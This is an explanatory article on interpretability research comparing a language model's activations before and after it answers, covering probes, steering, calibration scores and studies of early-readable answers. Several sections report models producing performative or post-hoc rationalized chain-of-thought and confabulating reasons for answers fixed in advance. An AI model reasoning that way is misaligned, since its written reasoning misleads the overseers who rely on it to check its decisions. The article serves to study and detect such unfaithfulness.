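# Comparing a language model's internal state before and after it answers

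## The two states and how they are read

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone who has its weights can record. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, often record these activations at two points. They record the pre-answer state at the end of the question, before the model has produced anything, and the post-answer state once the answer is complete. Both states reflect what the model computed from the question, but only the post-answer state also reflects the answer it produced.

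Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and many write out reasoning that may have little to do with how they reached the answer. If a model's activations before and after an answer differ in some regular way when either happens, a developer could catch it without checking every fact by hand. How much a developer can learn from the comparison depends on what the two states contain, which follows from how the network works.

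### One question through a transformer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample trivia question about the name for a hare's nest, which is "form". Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model writes "form", and a line break follows. The colon is the last prompt token, and the model picks the first answer token from the activations there. The answer tokens follow, perhaps one for "form" or several for a person's full name. The line break is the first token after the answer.

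Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied, has 62 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the terms that most later work uses. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

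Now number the positions. If the prompt has $n$ tokens and the answer has $m$, the colon sits at position $n$ and the line break at $n+m+1$. Write $r_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

$$h_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} = r_n^{(l)}, \qquad h_{\text{post}}^{(l)} = r_{n+m+1}^{(l)}.$$

Some studies take the post-answer state at the last answer token, $n+m$, instead. Kumaran and colleagues exclude that position from most of their analyses because a vector there represents part of the answer as well as any judgment of it. When the model picks "form", the activations at that token don't exist until the software feeds it back in as input, so recording a post-answer state means running the model for at least one more step after it picks the last answer token.

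Some papers use $h_{\text{pre}}$ for a state other than the one at the bare colon. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) records both vectors at the end of a prompt that asks the model to estimate its chance of being right. That request may cause the network to compute an estimate it would not otherwise have computed. In reasoning models, thousands of tokens of chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer) can lie between the two positions. The pre-answer state is still read at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning, but some studies take the second reading where the reasoning stops and others take it after the final answer.

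### Why writing does not overwrite the first state

It is natural to picture a single internal state that changes as the model writes, the way a person's state of mind does. A transformer has no such thing. It keeps a separate stack of vectors for every position. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, an attention head adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

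where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how it writes it, and the weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much comes from each position. The sum runs only over positions up to $i$. This restriction is causal attention, and it holds in every layer, so nothing at position $n$ can depend on a token at $n+1$ or later. Writing "form" adds a new stack of vectors and leaves the stack at the colon exactly as it was.

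The old vectors also stay in use. Recomputing them for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores two projections of them at every layer: keys, which help set the weights $A_{ij}$, and values, which supply the content. This store is the key-value cache, and attention heads at later positions read from it. (The cache does not hold the residual stream itself. A researcher who wants $h_{\text{pre}}$ has to save it at the time or run the text again.)

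Two experiments suggest that models draw on earlier states in this way. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a vector representing a concept to a Qwen model's activations while the cache for the first turn of a conversation was forming. It then removed the vector, leaving a trace only in the cache, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model mostly denied it in its written replies, but its internal scores showed signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the sensitivity of these scores to the injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

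Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closer to studying the pre-answer state. The researchers asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether the word was intended, the models usually answered that it was an accident. When the researchers added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the forced word, the models more often answered that it was intended. Adding the same vector after the word had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested.

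### Writing an answer and being handed one

The activations at a position depend only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point. So if someone pastes "form" after the colon, the vectors at the line break are the same, up to rounding, as if the model had written "form" itself. This lets experimenters collect answers in one run and study the post-answer state in another, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

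The equivalence holds only if the whole context matches, and in practice it often differs slightly. Kumaran and colleagues put the confidence instructions at the start of the prompt when they collected answers, but after the answer when they studied confidence. The model's stated confidence in the two runs correlated at 0.63, which is reasonable agreement but well below what identical states would give.

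Claude could disown "bread" because the forced word clashed with what the model had been about to say, which its earlier activations still encoded. If the experimenters had forced the word the model was going to choose anyway, there would have been no mismatch to detect. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a broader version of this effect. They had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from the other models, and measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions. Entropy is $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$ over the vocabulary, and it is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own previous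 predictions.

A post-answer state can reflect how expected the answer was, but not who wrote it. If a researcher gives a model wrong answers written by another system, the difference in the post-answer state may come mostly from the answers being unexpected rather than wrong.

### Probes, margins and interventions

The usual way to read a state is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations. To predict correctness, the researcher runs the model on many questions, marks each answer right ($z=1$) or wrong ($z=0$), and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

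$$p(z=1 \mid h^{(l)}) = \sigma(w^\top h^{(l)} + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. If a probe works on questions it wasn't trained on, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. But the model may not use the property for anything, and the probe may be detecting something that correlates with correctness, such as the topic.

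The logit margin is the difference between the model's scores for two candidate answers, and it needs no training. It shows how much more probable one answer is than the other at that point. If "form" scores 14.0 and "burrow" 11.5, the margin is 2.5, and "form" is about twelve times as probable ($e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$). With more than two options, Kumaran and colleagues subtract the average score of the alternatives.

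Steering shows whether pushing a state in a chosen direction changes what the model does. The researcher replaces $r^{(l)}$ with $r^{(l)} + \alpha v^{(l)}$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. To get a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations over 25 answers the model had rated almost certain to be correct, and subtracted the average over 25 it had rated as having no chance of being correct. All 50 answers were in fact correct, so the direction could not be separating right answers from wrong ones. They scaled the direction to 3% of the residual stream's length and multiplied it by 2 or 5.

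Patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it is enough to transfer a behaviour. A common version corrupts part of the input, then restores the original activation at a single position and layer. Suppose the model reports 0.85 confidence normally, 0.05 with the answer tokens scrambled, and 0.45 with one vector restored. Restoring that vector recovers $(0.45-0.05)/(0.85-0.05)$, or 50%, of the lost confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used both interventions, mostly around the line break after the answer, to find where a model's stated confidence comes from.

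Interventions matter because a property that can be decoded from a model's activations may have little or no effect on its output. G. and Lindsey could easily decode the entropy of a model's upcoming prediction from its activations, but steering along that representation barely changed the actual entropy. Steering along the representation of surprise did change it.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

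A probe's output and the number a model states when asked for its confidence are both confidence estimates, but they may disagree. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), even stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing. The same scores can be used to evaluate all of these estimates, and three are common.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct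 answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

Suppose a model answers four questions, two of them correctly, and three methods score its confidence. The calibration error uses two bins, split at 0.5.

| Confidence in the right answers | Confidence in the wrong answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
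| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.180 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but no help in spotting the wrong answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason not to report calibration error alone. The third row separates right answers from wrong ones every time but is poorly calibrated, because it gives 60% to answers that are never right. An improvement in one of these numbers from the pre-answer to the post-answer state is therefore weak evidence about the others.

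### Three things a state might encode

When a probe succeeds, the state it reads could encode at least three different things, and the phrase "the model knows" does not distinguish them. One is the answer itself, so that "form" is recoverable at the colon before the model writes it. Another is whether the answer is or will be correct. A third is the model's uncertainty, meaning how widely its probability spreads over "form", "burrow" and other possible answers.

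Uncertainty depends only on the model's distribution over answers, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A model that has learned a common misconception may assign 98% probability to a wrong answer, and one that assigns 50% to "form" may still answer "form" and be right. On ordinary trivia, uncertainty predicts errors well enough that a probe for either uncertainty or correctness will look like a probe for the other.

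There is some evidence that producing an answer and judging whether the model can answer may depend on different parts of the network. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a question correctly, scrambled the question's subject, and restored the activations one layer at a time. The yes-or-no judgement recovered most strongly around two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas earlier work on other models had located factual associations around one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues describe this as evidence about their prompts and interventions, not proof of a separate mechanism.

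The training experiment changes the weights, so it compares different versions of a model, which I think makes it less persuasive.

A model can evidently learn to answer more questions without getting better at judging which ones it can answer. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on new facts raised its accuracy from 39% to 51%, but the AUROC of its judgements about what it could answer fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. These judgements got worse in six of the seven models trained this way.

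The target for the model's confidence also differs slightly between the two positions. Finlay and colleagues point out that before the answer exists, the sensible target is the model's success rate on the question. If it would get six of ten sampled attempts right, the ideal confidence is 0.6. After the answer, the target is 1 if this particular attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. A pre-answer confidence of 0.6 and a post-answer confidence of 0.95 can therefore both be good estimates for the same question.

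### Confabulation and post-hoc rationalization

Confabulation is a fluent false statement that the model produces without the knowledge to support it. Mahowald (2026) gives an example from open-source models. Researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. The models can often detect that something is off but can't identify it, and when they name a concept anyway, it tends to be common and concrete, such as "apple".

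Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning that justifies an answer fixed before the reasoning began. In the "bread" experiment, for example, after the researchers forced the word and planted the matching vector, Claude accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind. That reason cannot have produced the word, because the researchers chose the word. Post-hoc rationalization is more worrying in a chain of thought, where the text comes before the answer and looks like its cause, although the model had committed to the answer from the start.

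Confabulation and rationalization can overlap, since a made-up reason is also a false statement. But a rationalized answer may well be true. A model could settle on "form" at the colon, write three sentences about the habits of hares, and then give the right word without using that reasoning. We can look for confabulation by checking whether the activations lack the relevant knowledge, and for rationalization by checking whether they already contained the answer before the reasoning.

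### Terms from psychology

Several of these papers borrow their vocabulary from research on human memory. A feeling of knowing is a judgement, made before answering, about whether one will be able to produce or recognise the answer. A retrospective confidence judgement rates an answer already given. Fu and colleagues use the first term in a "functional" sense and make no claim that the model feels anything. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the researchers ask the model for its confidence before it answers, so that the rating reflects whether it knows the answer rather than whether it can check one it has already given.

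A third term, "judgement of learning", causes confusion. Kale uses it for post-answer confidence, as does *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026). In psychology it usually means a prediction about future memory. For example, in the task described in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people memorise pairs of faces and names and then rate how likely they are to recall each name later. *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session* (Yeung, 2022) collected judgements of learning during study and the other two kinds of judgement during the test. Psychologists are not entirely consistent, since *Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments* lists the judgement of learning as retrospective. Still, the confidence that Kale and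 Cao and colleagues measure after an answer is retrospective confidence.

Research on humans offers a precedent for comparing states before and after an answer. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave people anagrams, showed them a word, and asked whether it was the solution. Participants rated their confidence either before or after responding. Confidence tracked accuracy in both cases, but less closely when they rated it before responding.

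## When the eventual answer becomes readable

When a model answers a question directly, its pre-answer state must contain at least the start of the answer, because the model computes the first answer token from that state. When the model reasons first, the next token may be "Okay" and the answer may be thousands of tokens away, so the pre-answer state doesn't have to contain the answer. Researchers have often found the answer there anyway on easy questions, but much less often on tasks that take several steps.

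### Answers that follow a short explanation

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read a multiple-choice question, explain their choice in one short sentence, and then give a letter. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the letter from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probes beat random guessing, even on datasets they weren't trained on. Other probes predicted the length of a response, the number of steps in a maths solution, and which animal the model would add to a story. For response length and the choice of animal, prediction improved with model size within each family of models, but not across families. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes.

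Dong and colleagues call this planning, which may be too strong a term. One of their questions asks where someone who wants to be around people might go, and "populated areas" is one of the options. A probe could predict the model's letter from whatever makes that option obvious, even if the model hasn't yet selected an answer. Beating random guessing doesn't rule this out, and the researchers leave open whether the model uses the information when it writes its answer.

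They also found that two attributes, the animal and whether a medical answer would be correct, were easy to predict at the start of a response, harder in the middle and easier again near the end. They attribute this to the model forming an outline, concentrating on local wording, and then returning to the overall goal. But they had trained their probes on prompt activations, so the dip may occur partly because tokens in the middle encode the information differently.

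### Long reasoning on easy and hard questions

A one-sentence explanation leaves a model little room to change its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much longer reasoning in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the letter the model would eventually give.

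Their main tool was the attention probe. An ordinary probe reads the activations at one token, whereas an attention probe reads them at every token so far and learns which ones to weight. In a simple version, with learned vectors $q$ and $w_k$,

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q^\top h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q^\top h_j}}, \qquad p(\text{answer } k) \propto \exp\Big(w_k^\top \sum_{i \le t} a_i h_i\Big).$$

The weights $a_i$ sum to 1, so the probe classifies a weighted average of the activations up to token $t$. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions, the best attention probe predicted the final letter 88% of the time, compared with 32% for the best single-token linear probe and about 28% for guessing.

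Boppana and colleagues find the answer at the start of the reasoning by reading the prompt's activations together, so it may not be readable from the pre-answer state at the last prompt token alone. Their linear probe had to work at arbitrary positions, though, and one trained only at the end of the prompt might do better.

The researchers compared the attention probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model give a letter at once. In the other method, they gave the partial reasoning to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which letter the first model would choose. They told Gemini not to solve the question and, if the text gave no clear sign, to reply that it couldn't tell.

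On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before the reader could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses (41%), the probe gave the final letter at least 90% probability throughout. On one question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in option B as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning text that reads like deliberation when the model is already confident of its answer.

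On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the divide between easy and hard questions was much less clear.

The reader was told to abstain when unsure, while the probe always had to guess, which probably widened the early gap. But this can't explain why the probe did so much better at the start of MMLU questions than GPQA questions. Training the probes only on MMLU can't explain it either, because forced answering needs no training and showed the same pattern.

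Model size mattered too. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Average probe accuracy was 55% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) and 73% for the largest (32 billion). For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. All four started out as Qwen models, so they differ from the full R1 in more than size.

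Some of the reasoning did accompany a change of answer. One question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe's prediction first moved towards the Python 2 answer, reaching 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning brought up the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Across MMLU, backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations were about half as frequent per step in the DeepSeek-R1 responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045). But the timing was inconsistent. On MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in DeepSeek-R1 and to come before one in GPT-OSS, and the results changed with the length of the window the researchers examined.

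### Stopping the reasoning early

If the answer is already readable, a developer could save money by ending the reasoning there. Boppana and colleagues simulated this by stopping as soon as the probe reached a chosen confidence and taking its letter as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. If the model normally got 90% of questions right, it would now get about 87%. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy, so the savings depend on the threshold and how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

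Even on the hard GPQA questions, about half the tokens made little difference to overall accuracy, which makes the contrast between performative and genuine reasoning less clear.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

In other tasks, the outcome is hard to predict from the model's internal state until just before it answers. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak or stay silent. The assistant is Qwen3-8B, which can respond with or without a chain of thought. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, before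 the decision itself, it was 0.976.

The conversations called for five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. A probe on the model's internal state before the reasoning identified the right kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, where chance is 0.20. By the end of the reasoning, this had fallen to 0.335. The internal state seems to encode the kind of situation first, and whether to speak only later.

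A high score at the end of the reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can pick up the decision from a closing sentence such as "so I should stay silent". Mendi and Bent raise this problem for probes of the model's stated reasons, and it applies to the decision as well. This makes their experiments on the text important. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, so the first result doesn't show that the model depended heavily on the missing half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points suggests that the content of the first half had a modest influence too.

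Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a version of the model to answer directly, and probes could read its decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. This is almost inevitable, since that version outputs its decision as the next token. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the direct version has different weights and doesn't reason before answering.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using the same weights with thinking turned off and on. The researchers trained detectors to identify when a model calls a tool though none applies, and when it fails to call one it needs. The detectors read selected MLP neurons instead of the whole residual stream. With thinking turned off, a detector at the end of the prompt identified Qwen3-4B's needless calls with an AUROC of 0.994. With thinking turned on, the AUROC at the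 same position was 0.609.

For the thinking models, the researchers also report average precision (AP), which is the fraction of a detector's flagged cases that are real errors, averaged over different cut-offs. A detector that guesses scores close to the share of errors in the data, so the score can be very low when errors are rare.

| Model | Needless calls, end of prompt | Needless calls, end of thinking | Missed calls, end of prompt | Missed calls, end of thinking |
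|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.415 | 0.674 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |

Missed calls were readable early in every model. Needless calls became more readable during the reasoning, but the jump in Qwen3-4B was the most extreme. In Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for needless calls fell from 0.927 to 0.743, while AP rose. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-4B made needless calls only 0.7% of the time with thinking on, compared with 29.7% with thinking off, so the detectors probably had few examples to learn from. For these detectors, Ke and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the model did the same thing in all eight attempts, which makes the outcome easier to predict from the prompt.

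The error rates may explain why the two errors behave differently. Thinking removed nearly all of Qwen3-4B's needless calls but left missed calls about as common as before (19.1% against 17.3%). If most missed calls happen on prompts where the model wouldn't have called the tool even without thinking, the prompt is enough to predict them. The few remaining needless calls may depend more on the particular reasoning the model produced.

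### Multi-step arithmetic

Researchers can use arithmetic problems to control how many steps an answer needs. Suppose B = 3, A = 2 + B and C = A + 4, and the model has to find C. This takes two additions, first for A and then for C.

The first version of a study by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), concluded that models solve single-step parts like A before the chain of thought begins and work out longer calculations while writing it. The revised version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), drops the claim about single-step parts, because a probe can learn sums from its training data. If those data include "2 + 3" with the label 5, the probe can learn to output 5 whenever the activations encode a 2 and a 3 being added, even if the model hasn't yet added them. When Kudo and colleagues used training and test problems that shared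 no arithmetic expressions, probes could read the one-step results before the chain of thought only about half the time. They now conclude, from tests on nine models, that models compute both the intermediate results and the final answer as they write.

### What makes an answer readable early

The clearest factor is whether the model has to answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's needless calls were almost perfectly readable from the prompt when the model made the call immediately, but barely readable when it reasoned first.

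If the model does reason first, the number of steps that depend on one another seems to matter most for when the answer becomes readable. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many of these steps it can do before it produces a token. Recalling what a term means may fit within that limit, but a chain of calculations may not, and the model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This would explain why the answer appears early on MMLU and later on GPQA and in arithmetic. It also fits the effect of model size, since a larger model can recall more facts and so has less to work out. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though, because deciding whether to speak in a conversation doesn't obviously take more steps than answering an MMLU question. That decision may depend on a fine judgement that the model hasn't made by the end of the prompt.

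The prompt can also make the answer easy to predict, because one option is obvious or because the model always behaves the same way on that prompt. A probe may then predict the answer correctly even if the model has not settled on one in any strong sense.

### Why the later reasoning may still matter

A probe can detect information that the model isn't using, so a readable answer doesn't prove that the text the model writes afterwards plays no part in its decision. When Ke and colleagues intervened on the neurons their probe weighted most heavily, the effect on tool calls did not differ significantly from that of control interventions ($p = 0.238$). Directions built from the neurons that contributed most to the residual stream did change the calls, even though randomly chosen neurons were about as good for detecting errors. The neurons that best reveal a decision may therefore not be the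 ones that produce it. Steering experiments can test whether an answer the model has already settled on shapes the explanation that follows.

The early answer may also be provisional. In the Python example, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that the model later abandoned. Even if the final answer matches the early one, the model may have reached it through the text it wrote, without using the early state.

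Altering a model's written reasoning can help show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues changed numbers in a model's reasoning just before a passage where it checked its own work, then asked again for the answer. In one example, the check looked careful and was correct, and the model followed it to the right answer. In another, the check also looked careful and was correct, but the model ignored it and gave a wrong answer.

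The early-stopping results are better evidence of wasted reasoning than readability is, because they show that most answers would have been just as good without the remaining reasoning. But that reasoning may still have served as a check, just as adding up a bill a second time can catch a mistake even though the total usually comes out the same.

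## Whether an early answer shapes the explanation

Even when a model's early and final answers agree, the model may have worked out the final one from scratch. If the early answer did influence the final one, it may have done so by shaping what the model wrote or in a way that didn't depend on the text.

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by changing a model's activations while it reasoned. They call an answer "pre-committed" if the model settled on it before its chain of thought. A 2023 Anthropic paper, *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, had already tested for post-hoc reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. Cox's earlier blog post, *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, counts reasoning as post-hoc only if the early answer also influences the final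 one.

### Reading the answer in four yes-or-no tasks

The researchers used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from premises about, for example, the order of three books on a shelf. Every prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The pre-answer state is the model's internal state at that final colon.

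The probe is about as simple as a probe can be. For each layer, Cox and colleagues averaged the pre-answer states of the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w^{(l)} = \mu_{\text{yes}}^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{no}}^{(l)}, \qquad s^{(l)} = \frac{h_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} \cdot w^{(l)}}{\lVert h_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} \rVert \, \lVert w^{(l)} \rVert}.$$

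The score $s$ is the cosine of the angle between a new question's pre-answer state and the direction $w$. A higher score predicts "yes". The probe requires computing only two averages, so it has little capacity to learn to solve the questions itself. The table gives the AUCs on 500 test questions per task, at the best layer for each model. Its last row gives the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned instead of answering immediately.

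| Model | Anachronisms | Social acceptability | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) | 1.2 | −0.2 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

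Fourteen of the 20 AUCs are above 0.9. Cox and colleagues expected the low figures on logical deduction, because reasoning helps most there and the models probably work out the answer while writing.

The last row only partly supports this. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions, where the early answer was much easier to read. Within logical deduction, the pattern was reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%) and had the most readable early answer, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least readable one. The smaller model got only 62% of these questions right, so its answers may have been too erratic for a probe to predict.

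### Steering towards the wrong answer

To find out whether $w$ affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the residual stream as the model wrote:

$$\tilde r_i^{(l)} = r_i^{(l)} + \alpha\, w^{(l)} \quad \text{for every } i > n.$$

Here $n$ is the position of the last prompt token. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers tried strengths up to 20. They steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, and always towards the wrong answer.

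Steering a model hard enough in any direction can disrupt it. As a baseline, Cox and colleagues therefore steered with a random vector $u$, drawn separately for each question, at right angles to $w$ and of the same length.

Steering along $w$ flipped the answer in over half of cases. That rate alone isn't very informative, since a model reduced to guessing would also flip about half of its correct answers, and the flip rate for random vectors did level off at around 50%. It is more informative that steering along $w$ flipped more answers than the random vectors did in all five models and all four tasks. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because the random vectors had less effect on these larger models.

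The baseline also included questions the model had originally got wrong. Those are probably easier to flip, so the comparison may understate the effect of $w$. But strong steering often produced text with no recognisable answer, and the flip rates exclude those responses.

### Two ways for the reasoning to go wrong

The sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is implausible because Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball. A model pushed towards "plausible" might write that Messi is a basketball player, that free throws are part of basketball, and that the sentence is therefore plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where at least one premise is false but the conclusion follows from the premises. Or the model might correctly place Messi in football and free throws in basketball, but still call the sentence plausible. They call this non-entailment, because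 the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. If a premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow, they label the response a hallucination.

The earlier blog post gives real examples from Gemma 2 9B. When asked about "De'Aaron Fox scored a bicycle kick", the steered model correctly identified Fox as a basketball player, then wrote that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. When asked whether Wayne Rooney threw a touchdown in the Super Bowl, it correctly said that Rooney was a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, but still answered that the sentence was plausible. GPT-4 classified 34 of 69 steered responses to sports questions as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation.

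The later study, with more models and tasks, gave messier results. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the flipped responses, then classify a random 200 of them again. The two runs agreed on 81.5% of labels. In the first run, 108 of the 200 were hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 5 sound reasoning, so more than half fit neither of the two predicted patterns. Hallucinations also became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that many of them simply reflect damage from the steering.

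Some labels are debatable too. One steered model defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing. The classifier labeled this as a false premise, but it's closer to a generous interpretation.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a study of multiple-choice questions, reports confabulation in three model families. The researchers found a direction that encodes whether the model treats an answer option as correct. It is present at the end of each option in the prompt, before any reasoning. Steering with this direction led models to confabulate support for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

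### Did the steering act on the reasoning or on the answer?

One objection Cox and colleagues address is that steering merely breaks the model's ability to reason. They reply that, if so, random vectors should have worked as well, and that a broken model couldn't select false premises that fit the wrong answer. This is a good reply for the confabulations, but it does little to answer the objection for the hallucinations.

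The other objection is that $w$ represents something about the content of the reasoning, so steering changes the text and the changed text produces the new answer. The paper responds with non-entailment, where the text stays largely correct but the new answer doesn't follow from it. It argues that the steering must therefore have reached the answer by a route that bypasses the text.

Adding $w$ could have changed the final answer directly, which would be a rather uninteresting effect. The researchers added $w$ at every position after the prompt, including the one from which the model picks its final answer. If $w$ pushes any judgement towards "yes", adding it there could change the answer regardless of the reasoning and of what the model had settled on at the start. The result would look exactly like non-entailment. The researchers randomised which option was (A) and which was (B), so $w$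 can't work just by favouring a letter, but a model could still turn a late push towards "plausible" into the matching letter.

The steering also left the pre-answer state unchanged. The formula applies only to positions after $n$, so later tokens could still draw on the original activations at the colon through the key-value cache. The models changed their answers even though the original answer was still encoded there. So a direction found in the pre-answer state can control the answer when added at later positions. The experiment doesn't test whether the pre-answer state itself normally has that influence.

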